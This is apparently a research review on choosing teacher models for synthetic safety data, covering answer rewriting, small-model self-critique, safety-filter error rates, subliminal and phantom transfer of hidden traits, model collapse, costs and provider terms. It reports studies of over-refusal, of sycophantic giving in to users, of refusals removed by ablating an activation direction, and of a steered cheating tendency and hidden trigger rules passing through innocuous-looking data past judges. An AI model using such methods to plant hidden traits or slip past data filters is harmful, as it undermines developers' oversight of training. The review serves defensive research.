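The steps had the same order of importance as in Anthropic's data. For a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on DoNotAnswer, a set of requests that a model should decline, the judge found the new answer more helpful than the original in 68.9% of cases and less helpful in 4.5%. The figures were 70.3% and 1.7% without rewording the request, and 20.9% and 76.0% without rewriting the answer. On a second set of requests, the new and original answers were about even without the answer rewrite.

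Manoranjan and colleagues then trained each model on its own rewritten answers and, separately, on answers rewritten by the much larger Qwen3.5-122B. After training on its own rewrites, Llama-3.1-8B produced answers that beat its original ones 89.7% of the time, compared with 83.4% after training on the larger model's rewrites. Phi-4 and two Qwen3.5 students showed the same pattern. These results suggest that the strongest available rewriter is not always the best choice. A likely reason is that a strong model that rewrites an answer from scratch also replaces the student's wording with its own, which creates a distribution gap between the training data and what the student would write.

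These results measure helpfulness, and safety was roughly unchanged. The same judge model also selected the training data, keeping only rewrites it rated more helpful than the originals, so part of the gain may reflect its own preferences. In a sample of 50, it agreed with the majority of human raters on 75.5% of helpfulness comparisons. Two other judge models that weren't used in the selection also preferred the trained models' answers.

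Research outside safety gives mixed evidence on how much the choice of generating model matters. *RODS* (2026) generates practice tasks for agents that use tools, and rewrites each task to make it coherent. Removing the rewriting step lowered the student's score by 5.13 points, and the share of tasks that passed a quality check fell from about 63% to 12%. Replacing the pipeline's 32-billion-parameter model with another model lowered the score by only 0.75 points. But *Improving Synthetic Data Generation for Argument Mining via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that shrinking the model that generated the data hurt more than shrinking the one that judged it. The judge only gave feedback for training the generator and never rewrote anything, so the result is little evidence about strong rewriters, but it does suggest that a good judge won't fully compensate for a weak generator.

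*BeyondWeb* (2025), like other pretraining studies, found that a small model was enough when the task was only to reword web pages. The best data came from OLMo-2-7B, which had the lowest benchmark accuracy of the models compared. A model that rewrites safety answers also has to notice what is wrong with the content and change it.

### Patterns that no single record shows

Critique and filtering usually work on one record at a time, so they miss faults that appear only across a dataset. Google DeepMind's team had this problem when it tried to teach Gemini how much initiative to take. The team generated examples in which a user asked an underspecified question and the model asked for clarification. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?".

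The team attributes the failure to missing contrast. If nearly every record has the form "in situation X, do Y", the student can reduce its loss by always doing Y, without being penalised for ignoring X. Rewriting the answers more carefully wouldn't help. The dataset also needs clear questions with direct answers, and the team found that mixing in ordinary training data reduced such problems.

The team built a three-pass search to find these patterns before training. In the first pass, a model reads batches of records and lists structures, phrases or behaviours that recur within each batch. The second pass merges the lists and drops any pattern that appeared in only one of them. In the third, the team turns each remaining pattern into a question for a judge model, which counts how often the pattern occurs in a larger sample, with separate counts for loose and unmistakable matches. The first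 pass can include speculative patterns because the final count shows which ones are common in the data.

The search found two patterns in more than a fifth of the records. Some answers opened by validating the user's feelings, and others with a verdict on the user's premise. The team removed the records with one pattern, retrained the student, and then did the same for the other. Verdict openings fell from 52% to 41% of the student's answers, and validating openings from 26% to 20%. The team had suspected that emotional validation made the student more likely to confirm a user's delusions, but the student's score on the safety test for this hardly changed. Both habits largely remained after the filtering, perhaps because the student already had them or because the ordinary training data contained them too.

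### Small models as their own critics

Bai and colleagues developed self-critique on models of up to 52 billion parameters, and found that revisions were more harmless when the model wrote a critique first. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the method with Llama 3-8B, which is about a sixth of that size. Zhang trained the model on 10,000 of its own revised answers to harmful questions from HH-RLHF, then used DPO on 5,000 pairs of its answers, with GPT-4o choosing the less harmful answer in each pair.

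The attack success rate on a set of harmful requests fell from 71% to 42%. The average score for ordinary conversation fell from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10, mostly because the model did worse on follow-up questions. Zhang did not report results from before DPO, so the study doesn't show how much of the safety gain came from the model's own revisions and how much from GPT-4o's choices.

After training, the model also began to end some answers by repeating a polite farewell over and over. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis, and concluded that self-improvement may appear only in larger models. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, since Zhang trained only one size of model, but the experiment does show that an 8-billion-parameter model can produce flawed revisions and then learn the flaw from them. Google DeepMind's pattern search, or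 even a simple script, would probably have found the repeated emojis before training.

In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Phan (2025) tested whether small models can find the harm in their own answers. They suppressed refusals in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by removing one direction from the models' internal activity. Each model then answered 90 harmful requests in six categories, criticised its answers and rewrote them, without further training.

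The two models based on Llama 3.1 improved the most. One of them, a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, produced no harmful rewrites in several categories, although each category had only 15 requests. Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B improved little because they often failed to detect the harm. Some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. The ordinary Llama model usually detected the problem but added a warning and left the dangerous content in place.

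Removing the refusals may have caused some of these failures. It lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy on a test of everyday moral judgement from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the Llama models lost less than one percentage point. The altered Qwen model almost always answered "no" when asked whether an action was wrong. It could still classify harmful situations in multiple-choice questions, so it had kept much of the knowledge but failed to use it in an open-ended critique. *Discourse Heuristics For Paradoxically Moral Self-Correction* (2025) describes a related weakness in unaltered models, which can recognise that their output is immoral but struggle to identify the cause.

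In *SHARD*, Mistral-7B also failed to repair its own answers. On DoNotAnswer, its rewrites were more helpful than the originals in only 22.9% of cases and less helpful in 55.2%. It mostly ignored the reworded request and repeated its first answer. Small size alone can't explain this, because Qwen3.5-9B's rewrites were more helpful in 63.3% of cases and less helpful in 11.8%, a better result than Llama-3.3-70B's. Parameter count seems to matter less than how well a model follows complicated instructions, which a developer can check by reading a few dozen rewrites.

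Other models can also check a small model's answers. Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, had four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters write several answers to each harmful request. An 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard scored the answers for safety, and a 13-billion-parameter model scored them for helpfulness. The researchers paired answers with different scores, trained the small models on these preference pairs, and generated new requests aimed at the models' remaining weaknesses. After training, the small models were 41.2% safer on attack requests than before. They were also 17.1% safer than copies trained on about 70,000 pairs with human supervision, while using as little as one-eleventh of the data. Saha and colleagues had first trained the safety out of these models to get a clean starting point, so part of the gain may come from safe behaviour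 that the models had learned earlier and could easily relearn.

### What a filter leaves behind

How much unsafe data gets through a filter depends on the teacher as well as the filter. Let u be the share of the teacher's answers that are unsafe, m the share of unsafe answers that the filter misses, and f the share of safe answers that it wrongly discards. The unsafe share of what remains is

$$r=\frac{u\,m}{u\,m+(1-u)(1-f)}.$$

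A filter that catches 90% of unsafe answers and drops 5% of safe ones has m = 0.1 and f = 0.05. If a teacher's answers are unsafe 10% of the time, the filter keeps 10 unsafe answers and 855 safe ones out of 1,000, so 1.2% of the remaining data is unsafe. If a weaker teacher's answers are unsafe 40% of the time, it keeps 40 unsafe answers and 570 safe ones, so 6.6% is unsafe. The unsafe share is more than five times as high with the weaker teacher, and the filter removes 39% of the records instead of 13.5%.

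*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) measured these error rates for four open safety classifiers on 100 human-labelled answers. The researchers then had a model rewrite the same answers as stories, which left the human labels unchanged. The last three columns of the table show the formula's results for their measurements.

| Classifier | Unsafe answers missed | Safe answers flagged | Unsafe data left, 10% teacher | Unsafe data left, 40% teacher | 40% teacher, answers as stories |
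|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 22% | 1.7% | 9.3% | 21.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 5.8% | 27.0% | 32.7% |

Only 50 of the answers were unsafe, so WildGuard's 2% is a single missed answer, and its lead over Llama Guard is too small to be meaningful. The gap between those two and ShieldGemma is large enough to trust. The change of style matters for synthetic data because a teacher with an unusual style could get more unsafe text past the filter. Classifiers can do much worse in harder conditions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared safety judges with 6,442 human-verified labels and found that they did little better than chance when the attacks, the models under attack and the types of harm differed from the judges' usual cases.

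A filter's errors tend to fall on particular kinds of answer, but the formula treats them as random. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken requests, people checked 500 of a judge model's decisions and found that it had missed 3 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 43 safe ones. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then gave related but harmless content, such as why the request was dangerous or what the user could do instead. Used as a filter, this judge would favour curt refusals, and the formula would count this bias only as a modest loss of data.

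How much harm the remaining unsafe data does is less clear. The most careful measurements are of image generators. *No Safe Dose* (2026) found that 16.6% of a generator's images were unsafe when its training data contained no unsafe images, 20.6% when 1.2% of the data was unsafe, and 26.2% when 9.6% was. The last two models trained on the same 96,000 unsafe images, mixed with different amounts of safe data, so the proportion of unsafe images mattered, not their number. If language models behave similarly, the 1.2% left in the first example would have a small effect, and adding safe data would reduce it.

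In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) trained GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers about coding, finance, health and law. In their results section, they describe the effect of 10–25% incorrect data as insignificant, but in their conclusion they describe a dramatic drop in performance and safety. The paper therefore doesn't establish how much incorrect data a student model can be trained on before it gets worse.

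Discarding records also removes data unevenly, because a weak teacher's unsafe answers probably cluster on the hardest requests, where the student most needs examples. Rewriting the answers keeps those requests in the dataset, which may be one reason Fang and colleagues gained so much more from revising Llama 3's unsafe answers than from deleting them.

Suppose the worked example also includes a rewriter that makes 90% of unsafe drafts safe and never makes a safe one unsafe. The filter flags 39 of 100 drafts from the teacher whose drafts are unsafe 40% of the time. If the developer rewrites only those 39 and filters them again, about 95 records remain in total, and 4.6% of them are unsafe because four unsafe drafts passed the first check and were never rewritten. If the developer rewrites all 100 drafts first, as Anthropic did with its advice dataset, and filters afterwards, about 92 records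 remain and only 0.4% are unsafe.

The lower figure assumes that the rewriter and the filter fail on different answers. If one weak model does both jobs, it may fail to change the unsafe drafts that it can't recognise as unsafe, as Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 often did. In the worst case, all four unsafe answers left by the rewriter would also pass the filter, and 4.2% of the final data would be unsafe. A second model from a different family, even a small one, might catch some of them.

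## Flaws that pass from teacher to student

A student can pick up a flaw from data in which every record looks fine. The flaw may come from the teacher's low capability, its bad behaviour, or a difference between teacher and student, and each has a different remedy. Small teachers passed on poor reasoning because of low capability, so a more capable teacher would have helped. OLMo 3 learned to give in to users who object from Qwen3-32B, the stronger of its two teachers, so a more capable teacher would not have helped there. A stock opening that recurs across a dataset may reflect only a difference in style, which a developer can dilute by mixing teachers.

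### A preference carried by lists of numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from unrelated training text. They told a teacher in its system prompt that it loved owls, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest, without the system prompt. Hughes (2026) reports in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that the student then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. The title quotes a student whose teacher had violent tendencies, although the training data never mentioned violence.

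The owl preference passed between models built from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a proof about a single training step. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and a small change Δ gives the teacher its trait. On the number prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output changes with each parameter. One step of gradient descent toward the teacher's outputs, with step size η, changes the student's parameters by

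$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change and usually points partly in the same direction. The prompts don't need to be about owls. But the argument fails for a student from another base model, because that student has a different J and its parameters don't correspond to the teacher's. The proof also covers only the first step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned.

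The proof doesn't directly apply to the owl experiment, because a system prompt changes no parameters. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that such a prompt acts much like one fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns to add a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along the vector's direction removed more than half of the behaviour it had picked up. A vector taken from OLMo 3 made Qwen's number lists harder to predict, which fits the failure of traits to pass between different models.

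### Traits that matter more than owls

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a tendency to cheat passes from teacher to student. They steered a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model, the teacher, to cheat in a chess environment where cheating is the only way to win. Students trained on its number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the tendency. However, these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, and those probabilities carry more information than the tokens it chose.

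Most safety data is plain text, which seems to carry hidden traits less well than a teacher's output probabilities do. Dubiński and colleagues trained another teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. Students trained on its probabilities for 90,000 number lists answered 23.5% of such prompts in French. A student trained only on the numbers needed 4.5 million lists to reach 17.0%, and fell to 8.5% by the end of training. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) also found that text transferred a hidden rule (refuse when a trigger appears) weakly or not at all.

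A teacher's text can still pass on a good deal to a student. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student on 11,000 of its answers to unrelated everyday instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, and to 59.8% in the best set-up. The student already had some of this skill, which may be why so little data was enough. A chat model also retains some of the unsafe behaviour that its safety training suppressed, so a teacher with weak safety behaviour might bring it back in the same way.

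The training method can matter as much as the data. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a strong preference for cats. Students named the cat as their favourite animal 3% of the time when training updated all their weights, and 87% of the time with the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead. Each figure comes from the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer for that method, so 87% is closer to a worst case than a typical result. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had attributed the effect to LoRA itself, but updating all the weights also passed on the preference strongly when students were trained on 500,000 different lists.

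Organisations that can't afford a frontier teacher often can't afford full training either, and using LoRA instead may make their students more likely to inherit the teacher's flaws. Some developers choose LoRA for its effect on what the student learns. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used a restricted adapter for some of their animal-welfare training so that the student would learn general features instead of memorising documents. The same restriction could also make a student more likely to pick up a hidden trait.

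### Is a close relative a risky teacher?

Data from the student itself or a related model often works best because the distribution gap is small, but subliminal learning is also strongest between copies of one model. The proof suggests that this conflict is limited, because when an unchanged student writes its own data, Δ is zero and it has no new trait to pass on.

An altered copy is riskier. A developer might remove the copy's refusals so that it can write harmful requests, then use it to write the ordinary answers that keep the student helpful. Those answers could pass some of the copy's tendency to comply on to the student, even if each one is harmless. This is an inference from the mechanism rather than a result from an experiment with safety data.

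Developers also use this kind of transfer on purpose. In deliberative alignment and in Anthropic's advice dataset, the teacher follows instructions when writing the data, and the developer deletes those instructions before training. The owl experiment has the same structure, except that its data has no visible connection to the instructions.

Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B may write alike, but they can't have started from the same weights because they differ in size. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) measured how much of an animal preference a student picks up from its teacher's number lists as the two models become less alike. They mostly used Pythia models with 160 million parameters, and compared each student with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control,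 and the median gain in those runs.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size (160 and 410 million) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

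Transfer therefore does not strictly require a shared base model, contrary to what early results suggested, but most of the effect disappears without one. Some of the strongest results between different Pythia models came after long training that also damaged the students' general language ability. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of letter counting from Qwen to Nvidia's Nemotron. The Nemotron student scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. For safety data, a teacher from the student's model family but of a different size looks like a reasonable compromise, since it keeps much of the similarity in wording and removes most of the hidden transfer.

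A weak teacher can still pass flaws to stronger students. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text, the 160-million-parameter Pythia passed its preference to every larger Pythia up to 2.8 billion parameters. When the roles were reversed, it acquired little from any of them.

Preferences can pass between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. In 2026, Draganov and colleagues had a teacher with a hidden preference answer everyday instructions, a setup they call phantom transfer. They removed every answer that mentioned the object of the preference, and used a judge model that knew what to look for to remove subtler signs. The preference still passed to students, even those from other model families. Feng and colleagues report that later studies found faint traces of it in the wording, which people and judge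 models can often spot. According to *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026), different teachers express the same bias through different words, so a fixed list of suspicious terms won't catch every trace.

In all these cases the flaw comes from the teacher's behaviour, and similarity between the models only affects how easily it passes to the student. Having a model from another family paraphrase the data might break up the number-like signal but could leave the slant in the wording. Using a teacher without the unwanted trait is more reliable.

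### When each model learns from the last

Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models can degrade when each generation trains on text from the one before, which researchers call model collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes it as a gradual loss of information about the real data. A bell curve gives the simplest case. Fit one to n data points, draw n new points from it, fit another curve to those, and repeat. If each fit estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's mean, the expected variance after g generations is

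$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_g^2]=\sigma_0^2\left(1-\frac1n\right)^{g}.$$

If each generation fits a curve to 100 points sampled from the previous generation's curve, only 37% of the variance is left after 100 generations. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) recounts the proof that the curve eventually shrinks to a single point. The variance estimate used here is biased slightly downward, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that biased estimates speed up collapse.

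Rare cases often disappear within a few generations. Suppose a type of request makes up one in a thousand of a teacher's records, and a developer draws 1,000 records to train the next model. The chance that the type appears at all is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. Once it is missing from a sample, later sampling can't bring it back. If this is repeated and each model reproduces only the frequencies in its training data, the type survives five generations about 27% of the time.

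In safety data, a rare case might be a nurse's question about a lethal dose, or a jailbreak in a language that appears in few training requests. Careful answers to unusual requests could also become rarer until the student gives only its most common refusal. The average attack success rate might hardly change, because such cases are just as rare in most test sets.

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argued that collapse doesn't occur if developers add synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing it. In the example above, the rare request would then stay in the data, but after five additions of 1,000 synthetic records, the original records would make up only a sixth of the total. Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* cites work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse, so each round may need fresh real data. *Recursive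 Learning Without Collapse* notes that a model trained on too much accumulated synthetic data can perform worse than one trained on real data alone.

Published safety pipelines seldom run for many generations, but short chains already exist. Pathmanathan and Huang, for example, used small teacher models that had themselves been distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The collapse studies don't establish a precise number of safe generations, because they did not measure refusals and the simple model of collapse leaves out the information that filters and human-written requests add.

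Collapse happens mainly because each model differs slightly from the one before it, and these differences add up even if no model behaves badly. Weaker models probably speed this up because they fit their data less accurately. A developer can limit the damage by keeping a set of real requests and checked answers in every round of training, with a minimum number for each rare type of request.

### Slant, weak languages and refusals

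Phantom transfer also provides some evidence about political and cultural slant. Draganov and colleagues instructed teachers to have hidden preferences for the United Kingdom, Catholicism or Ronald Reagan. When Feng and colleagues used data from these teachers, a small Gemma student picked up all three preferences. But a slant that a teacher acquired in its own training may be weaker than an instructed one, or so tied to particular topics that a general test misses it.

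Some popular open-weight teachers are evasive on certain topics. Brazilek and Tidmarsh cite research in which Chinese models tended to take American centre-left positions except on censored topics. A student trained on their answers might learn to avoid those topics, although any one evasive answer would look polite and harmless. Because the problem lies in the teacher's behaviour, a larger model from the same developer may not help. A second teacher from elsewhere could answer the affected requests, and comparing the two teachers' answers by topic would show where they differ.

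A teacher may be less capable in some languages and answer unsafely in them more often, which an average can hide. If a teacher answers unsafely 20% of the time in a language that makes up a tenth of the data, and 1% of the time in English, which makes up the other 90%, its overall rate is only 2.9%. The student may then be far less safe in the weak language than a developer would expect from the average. Zhang and colleagues suspect that students can magnify a teacher's small weaknesses, which is one possible reason their multilingual refusals backfired. A developer should measure the unsafe share separately for each language and find a more capable teacher for the weak ones.

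A teacher may refuse harmful and harmless requests alike because it can't tell them apart, which is a lack of capability, or even though it can, which is bad behaviour. *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in AI Distillation* (2026) models the first case mathematically and finds that a teacher that distinguishes hazards poorly limits how safe and useful its student can be at the same time. Reducing the number of refusals in the data won't fix this, because the student would also comply with more harmful requests.

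The safety teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but its students showed no over-refusal. They learned by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher's next-token probabilities guide its training. The test could have missed subtler over-refusal because it used ordinary instructions instead of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and counted the students' refusals by matching phrases. The result may not hold for ordinary SFT on refusals alone.

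A teacher's answers also don't show how strong its safety training is. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) compared ways of passing safety to a student with 1.7 billion parameters. When the student learned from text it had not written itself, its average attack success rate was only 0.31%, but later fine-tuning raised it to 15.47%. With on-policy distillation from a teacher that had received safety training only after pretraining, the rate rose from 1.78% to 15.82%. The student's safety lasted only when it learned through on-policy distillation from a teacher that had been safe since pretraining. That teacher also had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the difference came from how the teacher had learned to be safe and how it passed this on. A developer would see this difference only by fine-tuning the student again and repeating the safety tests.

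### Finding the source of a flaw

Testing the teacher for a flaw is a sensible first step, but it doesn't show how much of the flaw will pass to the student. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents that praised bears, and again used the teachers' probabilities to train students. When the praise came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teachers' preference for bears was about as strong, but their students picked up substantially less of it.

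A control student provides stronger evidence. In the letter-counting experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a second student on the same requests, but with answers from the original model. This control student scored 26.6%, while the student trained on the teacher's answers rose to 44.1%, so the improvement came from the teacher rather than the extra training. The same comparison works for safety data. If both students over-refuse, the developer should look at the requests and training settings. If only the student trained on the teacher's answers does, the developer can test whether that teacher's behaviour was the cause by training another student with an equally capable teacher from a different family. A flaw that remains with the second teacher but disappears with a stronger one points to low capability, while a flaw that remains with every outside teacher points to the distribution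 gap.

These comparisons work only if the tests can detect the flaw. When Feng and colleagues asked for a favourite animal in one word, many students answered "Qwen", but they still mentioned the teacher's favourite when answering everyday questions. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also came to prefer things related to the teacher's favourite, such as animals from the same group. If safety traits spread in the same way, a teacher that is lax about one kind of fraud could make its student lax about others, including kinds absent from the data.

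## Cost, licences and access

A developer who has found a teacher model without serious flaws still needs the money to run it and the right to use its output. A large AI company can use its own best model. A university that wants to publish its data, a small company that wants to sell a chat model, or a public body that holds confidential records usually has to choose between renting a frontier model and running an open-weight one. An open-weight model saves them little money on a small dataset, but the choice has more effect on what they are allowed to do with the data afterwards.

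### The price of a dataset

Providers charge by the token, with one price for text the model reads and a higher one for text it writes. Suppose a frontier model costs $20 per million tokens of output and a cheaper model costs $4.18. A dataset of 3,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each then costs $60 from the frontier model and about $13 from the cheaper one.

Those figures cover one draft of each answer. With rewriting and filtering, the cost is

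$$C=\frac{N}{k}\,\big(p_{\text{out}}\,t_{\text{out}}+p_{\text{in}}\,t_{\text{in}}\big),$$

where N is the number of records the developer wants, k is the share of attempts that pass the filter, t_out and t_in are the tokens written and read per attempt, and p_out and p_in are their prices. Suppose each attempt consists of a 1,000-token draft, a 500-token critique and a 1,000-token rewrite, and the model reads 7,000 tokens of instructions and earlier text along the way. If reading costs a fifth as much as writing and the filter keeps half the results, the 3,000 records cost $468 or $98.

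Strict selection costs more. Wang and colleagues kept about one record in 41 for *STAR-1*. The table applies that ratio to single drafts and also includes two sets of documents for midtraining. The smaller set is about the size Tice and colleagues needed when they added documents only at the end of base training, and the larger is close to the size of their full corpus.

| Dataset | Tokens written | At $20 per million | At $4.18 per million |
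|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 answers, one draft each | 3 million | $60 | $13 |
| The same, rewritten, half kept | 15 million | $468 | $98 |
| The same, one draft in 41 kept | 123 million | $2,460 | $514 |
| Documents, short final stage | 500 million | $10,000 | $2,090 |
| Documents, full corpus | 10 billion | $200,000 | $41,800 |

(The second row includes the cost of reading. The others leave it out.)

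Saving $47 on a single draft doesn't justify worse answers, and even the strictest selection costs less than many research groups spend on a conference trip. For 10 billion tokens, the $158,000 difference could decide whether a university attempts the project. Using the best model only for rewriting saves little at that scale, because rewriting every document generates another 10 billion tokens at that model's price.

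A small open-weight model on rented hardware can cut the cost much further. If one machine generates 5,000 tokens a second and costs $3 an hour, 10 billion tokens take about 556 hours and cost roughly $1,700. The real speed depends on the model and the hardware, but even at a tenth of that speed the cost would be about $17,000, well below $41,800. Writing documents is also the task small models have done best, at least when they had source material or a scenario to work from.

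### What the providers' terms forbid

The main providers forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for businesses and developers, customers may not "use Output to develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". A newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, so customers should check the current wording. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users of ChatGPT, contain a similar ban. They also forbid users to extract output automatically, which rules out collecting a dataset through an ordinary subscription.

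Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its services "to train competing AI models". Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* forbid using them to "develop models that compete with the Services". Public bodies get no general exemption. The same restrictions appear in the agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic sell to US public bodies through the reseller Carahsoft, in OpenAI's terms for teachers and in Anthropic's terms for schools. Anthropic makes an exception for uses it has expressly approved, so a university could ask for approval.

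OpenAI's agreement doesn't define "compete". A company that sells a general chat model trained on GPT-5.5's answers is probably competing, while a university that trains a 7-billion-parameter model to study refusals and never releases it probably isn't. The university's position is less clear if it publishes the weights, because others can then build products on them.

The ban would also cover a judge model's choice between two answers or a score that a filter uses, because the agreement defines output as whatever the services return for a customer's input. A developer who trains a student on answers from an open-weight teacher may therefore still fall under the restriction if GPT-4o picks the best ones.

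OpenAI does allow customers to fine-tune its own models through its services. They may also develop models that mainly classify or organise data, provided that they don't distribute or sell those models. A bank could therefore train a guard classifier on GPT output for its own applications, but this exception wouldn't cover publishing the classifier for others to use.

Customers own the output under the same agreement, but the restriction on training still applies. A customer who breaches that restriction can lose access. The agreement normally protects each side from claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits, but it doesn't protect a customer who breaches the restrictions. For small organisations, the legal risk may be a bigger problem than the $60 cost.

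A contract binds the people who accept it, so it is unclear whether these terms apply to developers who use published datasets. For example, GPT-4 generated most of WildJailbreak, but a developer who downloads it may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms. The dataset's own licence may still impose conditions.

### Licences for open-weight models

Licences differ between open-weight models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, labels the weights of Kimi K2.6, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b as unrestricted. It labels Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted in use. The two Kimi models have different labels even though both come from Moonshot, so a developer has to check the licence for the exact version.

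These labels describe the weights and don't cover what a developer may do with the models' output. Before generating data, an organisation should check the licence for any conditions on using output to train other models. It should also keep a copy of the licence, because a later version of the model may have a different one.

A small company that wants an OpenAI model as its teacher can download gpt-oss-120b instead of buying access to GPT-5.5, though gpt-oss-120b is much less capable.

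### Other limits of a rented model

Closed reasoning models usually show customers at most a summary of their reasoning, so a frontier model accessed through a paid API may not provide the full traces that deliberative alignment requires. With an open-weight reasoning model, users can see the whole trace.

A rented model may also refuse to write harmful requests. OpenAI's agreement forbids customers from bypassing its safety measures and lets the company suspend their accounts if they do. An organisation that runs the model itself does not risk suspension, although the model may still refuse.

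Confidential data is often the hardest problem for a public body. Lakara and colleagues found that an organisation's real queries can make generated requests more realistic, but these queries may contain medical details, financial records or the names of people seeking help. To use these queries with a rented model, the organisation has to send them to the provider.

Providers' business terms offer some protection for customer data. OpenAI promises not to use business customers' content to improve its services unless they agree, and ConductAtlas reports a similar commitment from Anthropic. Cheaper access can come with weaker protection. OpenAI may train on the content of individual users who don't opt out, and ConductAtlas notes that Google may use content from its unpaid services to improve its products. OpenAI's business agreement also requires a hospital to have a separate healthcare addendum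 before processing protected health information, and some services aren't designed for such information.

A public body's own rules may forbid sending records outside, even if a model provider promises not to train on them. It can keep the records on its own machines by running an open-weight teacher there. If it rents an open-weight model from a hosting company instead, the records go to that company and their protection depends on its terms.

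An organisation's location can prevent it from using a model, whatever its budget. OpenAI forbids access from outside the countries and territories it supports, and Google limits its Gemini API to certain regions.

Rented models also make research harder to repeat. A provider can change or withdraw a model, leaving researchers unable to regenerate a dataset made with it. OpenAI's terms for individuals, for example, allow it to discontinue its services with notice and a refund for unused payments. Others can still train on the original data if it was saved, but to test what the same teacher would have written with different instructions, they also need its weights and the original instructions and sampling settings.

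### How far behind the best open-weight models are

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single measure of capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a delay of three months and a difference of 7 points.

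The delay varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a delay of about seven months for reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly and, in October 2026, six to seven months for cyber capabilities. The cyber figure matters for safety data because a teacher model may need technical knowledge to judge which answers about hacking are dangerous.

Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. If that correction applied to Epoch AI's overall estimate, the gap would grow from four months to nearly eight. But some of the private tests may have run open models through hosting companies that degraded their performance, which would exaggerate the gap.

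A delay in months also doesn't show the gap in ability between models, which can be wide even after a short delay if the frontier is moving quickly. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2, with a score of 51, matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The leading closed model had by then reached 60.

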